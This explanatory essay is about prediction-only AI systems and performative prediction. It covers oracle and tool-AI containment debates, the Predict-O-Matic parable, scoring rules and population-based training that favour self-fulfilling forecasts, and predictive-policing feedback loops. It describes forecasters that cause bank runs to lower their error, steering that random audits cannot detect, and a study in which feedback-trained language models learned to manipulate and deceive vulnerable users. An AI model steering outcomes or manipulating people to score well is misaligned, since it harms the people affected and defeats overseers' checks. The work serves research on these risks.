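# How prediction-only AI systems influence their overseers and draw in more data

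## What a prediction-only AI is, and why it was thought to be contained

A prediction-only AI, or predictor, is a system that outputs only forecasts, probabilities or scores. People read the output and decide what to do about it. In credit scoring, a common example, a bank's model uses an applicant's income and payment history to estimate the probability of default, say 12 percent, and a loan officer decides whether to lend and at what rate. The officer is the overseer, meaning the person or body (such as a court) formally entitled to accept the output, reject it or switch the system off.

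A predictor is one kind of oracle, a highly capable AI that people restrict to answering questions. *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The entry describes a predictor as a system that takes a body of data and returns a probability distribution over future data. It also records two worries, that a predictor might pursue goals of its own and that it might influence people through its predictions. Early writers on oracles mostly worried about the goals. But a predictor can influence people without having a hidden goal, and economists had been arguing about the influence of predictions since 1928.

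### The containment assumption

The case for oracles as a safe kind of AI is short enough to write out:

1. The system does nothing except give answers.
2. An answer changes nothing until a person acts on it.
3. That person is free to ignore it.
4. Therefore people stay in charge, and the system cannot by itself change the world in dangerous ways.

This conclusion is the containment assumption, and it is persuasive. If the loan officer doubts the 12 percent prediction, the officer can call the applicant's employer and lend anyway.

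Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter report from their Oxford research center, the Future of Humanity Institute, argues that a safe oracle is easier to get right than a safe autonomous AI, which is probably the best argument for building one. In the report's example, libertarians, communists and Kantians who each set out to build a safe autonomous AI would have to write their own values into it. If they set out to build a safe oracle instead, they would all agree that it should stay confined and answer accurately.

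The same report already gave reasons to doubt that people would stay free to ignore the answers. Its abstract lists "simply becoming dependent" among the human weaknesses an oracle exposes, and it later raises the possibility that the system becomes so important to the economy that people dare not turn it off. Restricting the output to "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would hinder a system that tried to persuade people, but its answers could still steer human development. People could come to depend even on a system that has no ill will. Yet the report mentions dependence only briefly and doesn't explain how it would develop, though it discusses confinement and motivation at length. It ends by recommending that research on high-intelligence AI move toward oracles.

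### The argument over tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a stronger case for containment in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group on AI risk. The text is preserved in a post titled *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. Karnofsky called such a system a tool. It calculates which action A would maximize some parameter P, given an existing data set D, then summarizes the calculation for the user. An agent performs the same calculation and then executes A. The oracles in the earlier literature were confined agents. Karnofsky argued that a tool has no motives at all, so there is nothing to confine and no reason to expect trickery.

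Karnofsky also answered the objection that good scoring needs information and that gathering information is itself a kind of action. He replied that a tool takes D as fixed. He added that if more data would help, the tool can display that recommendation, and people can gradually give it more freedom to collect data, dropping steps of human review once those steps have proved to work as intended.

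This reply holds for a single run. When Google Maps ranks routes at eight o'clock, its display can't alter the traffic readings it has just used. But drivers follow the display, and by twenty past eight the readings include the congestion those drivers caused. So D is fixed within a run but can change between runs. The plan for dropping human review also fairly describes how overseers check less as the track record grows. The premise that people are free to ignore the output leaves out this step.

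In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) of the Singularity Institute objected that "just make suggestions" is an English phrase, not a specification. A designer would have to write down a criterion for choosing among possible displays, and that criterion would have to cover the screen, the people looking at it and the rest of the world. He also questioned how much human approval is worth. If a system recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure a cancer, and nobody can verify how the protein folds, the person who approves it is trusting the system without being able to check it. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what people gain by routing a plan through a human.

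A commenter on Karnofsky's text raised the most important question for predictors, which is whether the prediction function estimates what happens if people carry out the action or what happens if the computation prints it. The two can differ for a loan or a traffic jam, though not for a comet, and neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky worked through the difference. Much of the later argument was about whether tools would survive competition. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a later look back at the debate, cites the writer Gwern's view that autonomous systems would be worth more. That argument concerns people giving up on prediction-only AI and doesn't address what happens when they keep it.

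### The loop

Suppose the bank's model is clearly better than its officers at predicting who will default. The officers notice and overrule it less often, so interest rates and refusals now follow its scores. The model then starts to affect the defaults it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) points out that a high predicted risk brings a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The repayment records then go into the training data for the next version, along with any gaps in them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) notes that lending data can end up covering only the loans the bank approved. The next model fits this new record and looks accurate on it, so the officers trust it a little more.

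In one line: accuracy → trust → decisions → changed outcomes → new data → accuracy.

Any of these links can fail. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes drivers leaving a concert who are all shown the same side road as the fastest route and jam it. The prediction changed the outcome and was wrong as a result, which should reduce trust in the system. The paper also describes US school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that staff can help them. These predictions are meant to change the outcome, so if the predicted failures keep happening, the help isn't working. More data also doesn't automatically improve a model, and economists have studied that link mainly in search engines.

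This loop raises two separate questions. The first is whether training, or the choice between rival models, favors predictors that push people toward outcomes that are easier to predict. The second is whether a predictor steers people even without such selection, just because they act on what they read. The two problems need different remedies. A better training rule might remove the selection, but the bank would still charge high rates to the people its model marks as risky.

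### Predictions that people hear

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. His reason, as summarized in the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), was that a forecast with authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome being forecast.

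The best-known illustration came twenty years later, in Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Merton imagined a sound bank in 1932, the Last National, whose depositors hear a rumor that it is insolvent. Those who believe the rumor line up to withdraw their money, the line alarms the rest, and the bank fails. Astronomers' predictions, by contrast, don't affect the orbit of Halley's comet. Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make the belief true. He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy" that defeats itself, only in a footnote.

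Merton also pointed out that after the crash, whoever spread the rumor can cite the crash as proof. He applied the idea mainly to race. White union members kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of union jobs, many of those workers had little choice but to cross picket lines, which seemed to confirm the unionists' belief. The belief lost its support only where unions changed their policy. Merton reports that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries that admitted Black workers. Under the old policy, further observation would have kept confirming the belief.

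Merton's prophecy starts out false. A forecaster who instead tried to publish a true forecast by allowing for the public's reaction seemed to face an infinite regress. Grunberg and Modigliani describe this regress in a later note, *Reflexive Prediction*. The forecaster corrects for the reaction, people react to the corrected forecast, and so on.

This regress can settle on a stable answer, as a simple example shows. Suppose a candidate would win 60 percent of the vote if no forecast favored either side, and each point of forecast support above 50 lowers the result by a quarter of a point because supporters stay home. A published forecast of 60 then produces a result of 57.5, and a forecast of 57.5 produces about 58.1. The corrections shrink with each step, and a forecast of 58 produces a result of 58. That number is a fixed point, a prediction that is still correct after people react to it.

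Two 1954 papers proved that such points exist quite generally. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon dealt with election forecasts. In the proof, R(p) is the outcome that follows when the public prediction is p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. At p = 0 the outcome cannot be below the prediction, and at p = 1 it cannot be above it. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, then R(p) = p for at least one p from 0 to 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to drawing a line from the left side of a square to the right, which nobody can do without touching the diagonal unless the pencil leaves the paper or the square. For many quantities at once, the proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology. The argument doesn't require the corrections to shrink, so the fixed point would exist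 even if voters reacted so strongly that each correction overshot the last.

A forecaster might not be able to find it, however. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that Simon's 1954 forecaster must know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a general model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* disputes Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem altogether.

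Containment is harder because there can be more than one fixed point, meaning a forecast that is correct when people believe it. If Merton's depositors expect a bank run, there is one, and if they expect no run, there is none. Palacio-Vera separates "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers trying to avoid a traffic jam are hermits. Among trackers, a forecaster whom everyone believes can publish a correct prediction even where no correct private one was available, because the announcement determines what people do. The possibility of several fixed points weakens the Oxford argument that libertarians and communists could agree on an oracle by asking only for accuracy. Two answers could both be accurate, and the bank's depositors would care which one the oracle gave.

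### Data that depend on the model

Machine learning developed without this literature. Its standard theory assumes that past and future cases come from the same fixed distribution, D. Perdomo and colleagues replaced D with D(θ), the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises when people act on a model with parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts). A prediction is performative if it changes the probability of the outcome it is about. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where "I apologize" is performative because saying it performs the apology.

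The quantity to watch is the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

In words, it is the model's average error ℓ over the cases z that its own deployment produces. Since θ appears in both the error and the distribution, "the best model" can mean two things. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each candidate is measured on the data that its own deployment would produce.

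Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which can stand in for the loan desk. Say that 70 percent of strong applicants and 30 percent of weak ones would repay if the forecasts had no effect. Say also that a forecast moves the repayment rate by a fifth of its distance from 50 percent, because good forecasts bring cheap loans and bad ones bring dear loans. With equal numbers of each kind of applicant, their formulas give:

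| Model | Forecast of repayment (strong / weak) | Actual repayment (strong / weak) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted as if forecasts had no effect | 70% / 30% | 74% / 26% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 75% / 25% | 75% / 25% | 0.1875 |
| Performatively optimal | 83% / 17% | 77% / 23% | 0.183 |

Ordinary retraining leads from the top row to the middle one. Each round just fits the latest records, and nobody compares models by their effect on borrowers. Yet weak applicants end up repaying 25 percent of the time instead of 30, and the forecast matches, so steering can happen without selection. The bottom row has the lowest error even though its forecasts are exaggerated, because exaggeration drives the two groups further apart and makes each easier to predict. A bank that tried many models and kept whichever scored best after deployment would be selecting for steering,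 even if nobody at the bank thought of it that way.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make this distinction by splitting performative risk into two parts. The first, which they call learning, is how well a model does on the data already in hand. The second is the change in its error when its own deployment shifts the data, and a model that lowers its error this way is steering. The exaggerating model scores worse than the stable model on the data the stable model produces, 0.194 against 0.1875, and its advantage appears only after it is deployed. This is also why an optimal model is hard to certify. An analyst can confirm that a model is stable using only the data it produced, but Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that confirming it is optimal requires knowing how every alternative would have performed on the data that alternative would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points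 to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges when the error function has a sufficiently sharp minimum and responds smoothly to changes in the data, and the population doesn't react too strongly to changes in the model. Under those conditions, the distance to the stable point shrinks by at least a constant factor each round (to a fifth in the loan example). If any of the conditions fails, the theory doesn't guarantee convergence, and the model and the data may keep changing in response to each other indefinitely.

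The 1954 results once seemed academic because they required the forecaster to know R, but that requirement has since weakened a great deal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a learner can make calibrated forecasts without knowing beforehand how people will react, by publishing forecasts, watching what happens and adjusting. Among the people who get a forecast of 30 percent, about 30 percent have the outcome, and this calibration also holds within subgroups. The method works even when reactions jump abruptly, because it can randomize its forecasts. The result covers predictions that change outcomes but not people's recorded features, and it assumes that outcomes are bounded.

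A forecast can be calibrated and still be nearly useless. Suppose the depositors of a hundred small banks act on a published forecast. If it gives every bank a 50 percent chance of a run, about half of them have runs, at random. If it gives every bank a zero percent chance, none do. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the first doesn't help identify which banks will fail, and it causes about fifty failures. Perdomo proves that this can happen in general, and notes that someone looking at the resulting data might conclude that the predictor was very good and had no influence. An overseer who followed the Oxford report's advice and checked a random sample of the answers would find nothing wrong. To detect the influence, the overseer would have to treat some cases differently from what the prediction recommends, as Merton's unions did when they admitted workers they had excluded.

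## The Predict-O-Matic story and the experiments that tested it

In October 2019 Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), posted a short story on LessWrong called *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. In the story, a company develops a machine-learning system to answer questions about the future and trains it only for accuracy, but problems start when people believe its answers.

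The story makes several claims that are easy to confuse. The simplest is that predictions can be self-fulfilling. "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise," Demski writes, and the same is true of a predicted fall. Merton's bank run works the same way, except that it starts with a rumor instead of a prediction from software.

Demski also claims that training for accuracy creates pressure toward a more predictable world. The narrator keeps thinking of the boot in Orwell's *1984* that stamps on a human face forever, and imagines this happening without politics or spite, because it would be a "nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". But the pressure depends on how the forecaster earns rewards. In a prediction market, a trader can profit by betting on an unlikely event and then causing it, which makes the world less predictable.

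The story claims that influence can arise without anyone designing it. In one scene, set inside the trained system, a cluster of connections has begun to plan. Training preserves the cluster because its useful output outweighs the small errors it introduces when it pursues other goals.

Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, looked for cases outside fiction in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*. In the summer of 2014, a forecast predicted up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 if nobody did anything more to stop the epidemic. The figure was far too high, but people later credited it with prompting the international response that helped prevent the worst case. The forecast probably changed the outcome in a way that made it look wrong.

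Sempere gave much less evidence for the pressure toward predictability. The one example he listed for it is permanent surnames, which officials deliberately introduced to count, tax and conscript people more reliably. He ended by asking readers for more examples of prediction systems that make the world more predictable, so at that point the claim rested mostly on argument.

### A bank with two correct forecasts

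Suppose a system publishes a probability p that a certain bank will have a run this month. If p is below 0.5, most depositors stay calm and the true chance of a run is 0.30. If p is 0.5 or higher, depositors rush to withdraw and the true chance is 0.98. So the published probability is accurate at two fixed points, 0.30 and 0.98.

Now grade the forecasts by squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. When the true chance is q, the expected error is:

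q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term measures how far the forecast is from the truth. It is zero at both fixed points, so both forecasts are honest. The first term is the uncertainty in the event itself, which a forecaster can reduce only by changing q. This term is 0.21 for the calm forecast and about 0.02 for the forecast that causes the run. Selecting systems for accuracy in this case therefore favors those that cause the run, because their error is about a tenth as large.

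The advantage is large enough to reward dishonest forecasts too. A forecast of 0.55 also sets off the run, so the forecast is wrong by 43 percentage points. But its expected error is only 0.2045, slightly lower than that of the correct forecast of 0.30.

The problem remains under the logarithmic rule, another standard way to grade forecasts, which developers also use to train language models. The expected penalty is 0.61 for the calm forecast and 0.10 for the forecast of a run. Both this rule and the previous one are proper scoring rules, which reward honest probabilities as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) points out that such rules give better expected scores when the outcome is closer to certain, so a forecaster who can affect the outcome gains by making it more certain.

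Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a bank run with a smoother reaction. In their example the probability of a run after a forecast of p is:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This has fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent. The forecasts of 10 and 90 percent have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so a forecaster who had to be correct would have no reason to choose the one that makes a run less likely. A forecaster who is free to exaggerate does best by predicting a run with certainty. The run then happens 94.6 percent of the time, and the expected error falls to 0.054. The best exaggeration in the other direction, a forecast of about 3 percent, only reduces the error to 0.078. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score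 is almost never a fixed point.

The result depends on people reacting in the direction of the forecast. Suppose instead that a warning brings in regulators, so that the chance of a run is 0.70 after a forecast below 0.5 and 0.10 after a higher one. Then no forecast is correct, and the forecaster gains nothing by causing a run. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes this lack of a correct forecast as the problem with self-defeating prophecies.

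### Maxwell's objection

The bank example shows which forecast scores best, but not that a learning algorithm would find it. Two days after the story appeared, John Maxwell (2019) argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that an ordinary learning algorithm wouldn't.

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to fit a fixed list of past situations and outcomes. It doesn't compare what would happen after one answer with what would happen after another. If the records include facts about the system itself, the system processes them like any other facts. Maxwell called this dualism, after the philosophical view that the mind is separate from the physical world.

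Maxwell contrasted a dualist system with a stock analyst who is about to write that Acme's shares will still be overvalued in a month. The analyst realizes that the column would make investors sell, drops it, and searches for one that would still be true after people had read it. A naive predictor doesn't perform this extra search unless someone builds it in. Maxwell offered $100 to the first commenter who could explain crisply how a dualist system might go wrong.

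In the same year Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew a distinction that helps here. Their diagrams use arrows to show what affects what. For a system trained on past records, the diagram is roughly:

question → answer → score ← outcome

If a system's answer can't affect the outcome, the system can improve its score only by predicting the outcome more accurately. But if developers grade a stock-price system on prices recorded after traders have seen its forecasts, the system can also improve its score by changing the price. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a trusted system that predicts a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. The prediction quickly bankrupts the company, so the system gets a perfect score.

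They also say that a system trained without the extra arrow will keep acting after deployment as if its answers had no effect, even if they do. That supports Maxwell, at least for a model that developers train on old records and then freeze. One of his commenters, Lukas Finnveden, argued that if developers let the system make forecasts and then train it on what happens next, the training will favor models that find self-fulfilling answers. Maxwell replied that this sounded like reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which wasn't the design he had in mind. Finnveden agreed, but thought a developer could easily set up such a system while believing it was ordinary training on data.

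Demski responded that the line between searching for a self-fulfilling answer and stumbling on one is blurry. Suppose someone often asks the system what they will do, and tends to do whatever it predicts. Their behavior becomes a little more regular. The system learns the new pattern, especially the predictions that worked well as suggestions, and the behavior becomes more regular still. No part of the algorithm searches for this result, but Demski argued that the system and the person together are in effect optimizing for it.

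Vanessa Kosoy, another safety researcher, gave a numerical example of a similar process in the same discussion. The outcome is either A or B. When the system predicts A, A follows 99 percent of the time, and when it predicts B, B always follows. The system wrongly assumes that its predictions have no effect. It estimates how often each outcome occurs and predicts A or B at random in those proportions. If half its predictions are B, then B occurs 50.5 percent of the time, so the estimate for B rises and the system predicts B slightly more often. This continues until the system predicts only B, the outcome whose prediction comes true more reliably, even though it never compares the two.

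Refitting doesn't always lead there. In the first bank example, if the system starts with a forecast of 0.40, runs occur 30 percent of the time, so it moves to 0.30 and stays. If it starts at 0.60, it ends at 0.98. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that repeated refitting could be safer because the starting point, rather than the score, determines which fixed point the system reaches. The depositors of the second bank would still lose their money, but the system would not be searching for banks that its forecasts could ruin.

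Maxwell's case for frozen models is also weaker than it looks. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety, objected in the comments that training favors simple models. A model that has to represent its own predictions could save space by reusing the machinery that makes them, and would then in effect recognize itself. I think Rubi and Johannes give the stronger reason for doubt in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*.

 

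In the historical record, the model's own predictions never changed an outcome. A model that would account for its influence and one that would ignore it can fit the record equally well, so training can't distinguish them. Rubi and Johannes thought that a system that ignores all its effects was unlikely to arise by default, and they knew of no training method that would make it more likely.

### Selection among short-sighted learners

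Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested which training methods lead to steering. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself caused. They distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that a learner responds to. The arrow from answer to outcome shows that the incentive exists. The incentive is hidden if the learner wouldn't learn to steer even with plenty of capacity and training.

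They built two "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner should exploit any incentive that isn't hidden. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if its forecast for one number is above 0.5, the other stops varying on the next step. Exaggerating that forecast adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error on average, but makes the next prediction easier.

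In the other test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. Steady cooperation earns 0 per step, while steady defection loses half a point. The researchers set the learner to count only its immediate reward, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it means the learner is giving up immediate reward to improve its future circumstances.

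Learners trained the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added an outer selection step called population-based training. Many learners train side by side, and at regular intervals the procedure replaces the worst-scoring 20 percent with copies of the best-scoring 20 percent and randomly varies the settings. In large populations, learners often failed both tests. Each learner was still short-sighted, and the scoring of predictions and moves hadn't changed. But a learner that happened to make its own future easier had a better score at the next selection, so the procedure copied it.

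As the researchers expected, failure was more common with short intervals, which give the selection step more chances to act, and with large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner worth copying. More surprisingly, the learners could fail even when selection took place after every step and so couldn't directly reward long-term results. Krueger and colleagues think this happens because cooperation is correlated from one step to the next. A learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated a step ago, so it is probably benefiting from that now.

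They found support for this in a control experiment with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. The setup had no outer selection step and counted only immediate rewards, yet in three of five runs the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. So removing the selection step isn't a complete safeguard, because a system can also learn to steer from data in which its past and present behavior are correlated.

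The third experiment simulated a news recommender that predicts which article a user will click. Showing an article increases the user's interest in similar ones, and users who like what they see come back more often, so the recommender changes its audience however it is trained. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60 percent. Below that, those trained with population-based training changed their users less than the ordinary ones did. This suggests that a recommender has to predict fairly well before it can benefit from steering its users, though a simulation this simple can't show where the threshold would be for a real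 product.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners among separate copies of the environment. When one learner makes the future easier, another gets the benefit, so steering no longer helps a learner beat its rivals. In the unit tests, this reduced steering to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, although with ten learners and selection at every step, cooperation still reached 20 percent in some cases. Context swapping didn't work well in the news simulation. It also requires copies that don't affect one another, and a company that forecasts bank runs has only one banking system.

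The closest test on language models rewarded approval rather than accuracy. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on feedback, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, which made the manipulation harder to detect. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on a language model scored on its forecasts of outcomes that its readers can affect.

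### Keeping the model that did best

Developers can create an outer selection step without any special algorithm. Say a company has two versions of the bank forecaster, one that always gives 0.30 and one that always gives 0.98, and it tries each on ten banks in separate towns. On average, three of the ten banks given 0.30 have runs, and nearly all of the ten given 0.98 do. The 0.98 version, which causes the runs, has the lower average error about 99 times in 100, so a manager who keeps the more accurate version will almost certainly keep that one.

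Testing on older records would have led to the opposite choice. If 30 percent of such banks had runs before the company published any forecasts, the expected error on those records is 0.21 for the 0.30 version and 0.67 for the 0.98 version. On records collected after the launch of the 0.98 version, the ranking reverses again, with expected errors of 0.48 for the 0.30 version and 0.02 for the 0.98 version. The choice therefore depends on whether the test data already contain the effects of one of the candidates.

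*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) treats choosing among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, as part of training. Choosing a checkpoint by its error after deployment creates selection pressure toward models that steer the world, even if every checkpoint learned only from old data. The paper's proposed design forbids choosing checkpoints this way, under a requirement called consequence-invariant training.

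An ordinary A/B test, in which a company gives each version its own group of users, has the same weakness if it runs long enough for the users to change, because each version then benefits from its own influence on them. The company could swap contexts by moving users between versions at short intervals, but the news simulation gives little reason to rely on that.

Hudson lists economic competition as another form of selection. Even if each forecasting company tests its models only on old records, the market selects on results after deployment when clients leave companies with worse track records.

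How much this matters depends on how strongly people react. In the earlier loan example, the exaggerating model beat the stable one by less than 0.005, and an ordinary difference in skill could easily outweigh that. In the bank example, the advantage is 0.19, which most improvements in forecasting could not match.

Hudson also ran a small experiment in which a model predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker tended to choose the one with the best predicted result. Hudson deliberately let training take account of how the predictions affected that choice, so the experiment shows what steering does, not how likely it is to arise. The model became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose, but its accuracy across all eight rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. In real use, a developer could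 check only the predictions for chosen actions, so the model would have seemed to keep getting better.

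## Predictive policing: forecasts that choose their own training data

Patrol officers find crimes in the places they patrol. If a forecast sends them to one street, they record more crimes there and the next forecast uses those records, while similar crimes a mile away may go unrecorded. This leaves a gap in the police department's data much like the one in Hudson's experiment, where a developer could check only the predictions people had acted on.

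The best-known system for forecasting crime by place is PredPol, which the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) began using in 2011. Its maker renamed it Geolitica in 2021. MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* put the number of departments using it at about 50. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe how the algorithm worked in Los Angeles. It divided the city into boxes 150 meters on a side, roughly a city block. Early each morning it estimated the rate λ at which crimes would occur in each box at time t:

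λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

μ is the box's background rate, estimated from a year of records. The sum adds extra risk for each past crime in the box, where tᵢ is the time of the crime, on the theory that crimes set off further crimes the way earthquakes set off aftershocks. θ is the average number of further crimes each crime triggers, and ω is how fast the extra risk fades. The software put the 20 highest-ranked boxes on a map, and commanders handed out copies at roll call. Officers with no calls to answer had orders to "get in the box" and use their own judgment once there.

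### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop as an urn of balls in two colors, one for each of two districts, North and South. The urn starts with one ball for each recorded crime. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that color. If the patrol finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same color. A district with more recorded crime therefore gets more patrols, and only a patrolled district can gain a ball. The goal is for a district with 60 percent of the crime to get 60 percent of the patrols.

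Suppose the two districts have exactly the same amount of crime, and a patrol in either one finds a crime 10 percent of the time. Earlier patrols favored North, so the records start at 6 for North and 4 for South. The department makes 100 patrols a week. It can divide them in proportion to the records, as in the urn, or send them all to the top-ranked district. On average, the records then grow like this:

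| | Patrols in proportion to records (North / South) | All patrols to the top district (North / South) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 / 4 (North has 60%) | 6 / 4 (60%) |
| Week 1 | 12 / 8 (60%) | 16 / 4 (80%) |
| Week 2 | 18 / 12 (60%) | 26 / 4 (87%) |
| Week 3 | 24 / 16 (60%) | 36 / 4 (90%) |

After three weeks under the proportional rule, the department has four times as much data but is just as wrong as when it started. North gets 50 percent more patrols than South, so patrols find 50 percent more crime there, which seems to justify the extra patrols. Chance can make the error larger or smaller. Ensign and colleagues show that North's share eventually settles at a random value, and the probability of each value depends only on the starting balls. If each district starts with one ball, every final share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely.

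Under the other rule, North has nine times South's recorded crime by the third week. The records would look the same even if South had twice as much crime as North. An analyst who checked the forecast against each week's new records would find every new crime in the district the forecast had ranked first. The forecast would look perfect, and its track record would grow each week, although nobody had learned anything about South since the first day. In the earlier loan example, the forecasts changed how many borrowers repaid, but the bank still saw who did. A crime forecast can determine which crimes are recorded even if it doesn't change how much crime occurs.

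Ensign and colleagues also proved that when crime rates differ even slightly between districts, the proportional rule eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime. This happens even if patrols find crime 10 percent of the time in one district and 11 percent in the other, but it can take a long time. If each district starts with 100 records, the one with more crime needs about 200,000 before it has twice as many as the other, which would take a force making 1,000 patrols a day roughly eight years. Patrols concentrate sooner if the software discards old records.

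### Crimes that residents report

Police records also include crimes that residents report. A burglary victim calls the police whether or not a patrol was nearby, so reports keep coming from South even if no officer goes there. Ensign and colleagues call these "reported incidents" and call the crimes that patrols find "discovered incidents."

They worked out what happens when a forecast learns from both, using two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 incidents of drug use a day. The busier area should get 56.7 percent of the patrols. If patrols and residents both record crime in proportion to its true rate, their equation for the urn gives these long-run results:

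| Weight on discovered incidents | Patrols sent to the busier area |
|---|---|
| 0% | 57% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 100% | 100% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that reports reduce the distortion without removing it. But when reports and patrol data have equal weight, the error is only about three percentage points, so a severe runaway requires data that come mostly from patrols. Drug possession data fit that description much better than burglary data do.

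Residents' reports are biased too. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) cites a federal finding that only 41 percent of victims of violent crime told the police, and that white victims were less likely to do so than Black or Hispanic victims. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulates 300 days of policing in Baltimore and similarly assumes that residents report a crime 40 percent of the time. It compares forecasts that learn only from crimes patrols detect with forecasts that also learn from residents' reports.

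Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that changes only the data going into the software. When a patrol discovers a crime, the department keeps the record with a probability equal to the share of patrols that went elsewhere. In the first week of the proportional example, 60 patrols find 6 crimes in North and 40 patrols find 4 in South. The department keeps 40 percent of North's new records and 60 percent of South's, which leaves an average of 2.4 from each. This discards more than half of the new data, but the rest correctly shows that the districts are equal. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people they have oversampled. Reported incidents don't need this correction, because they don't depend on where patrols went.

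The researchers tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm with Oakland data, simulating a year of policing 300 times. Without it, the predicted rates varied wildly from run to run and didn't settle at the true ratio. The correction kept them around that ratio, though they were still noisy.

The correction doesn't work if a department sends every patrol to the top-ranked district, because South then produces no new discoveries to reweight. The department would have to send some patrols to low-ranked areas just to find out what happens there. The method also assumes that patrols find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If officers in North search more people, or write up conduct that officers in South ignore, discounting for the number of patrols leaves that bias in the data. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work if this assumption fails.

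### Drug arrests in Oakland, burglaries in Los Angeles

The Oakland data came from Lum and Isaac (2016), whose *To predict and serve?* made the feedback loop widely known. They combined a national health survey with a synthetic population of the city to estimate where people used illegal drugs. Estimated use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests in 2010 were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighborhoods as elsewhere.

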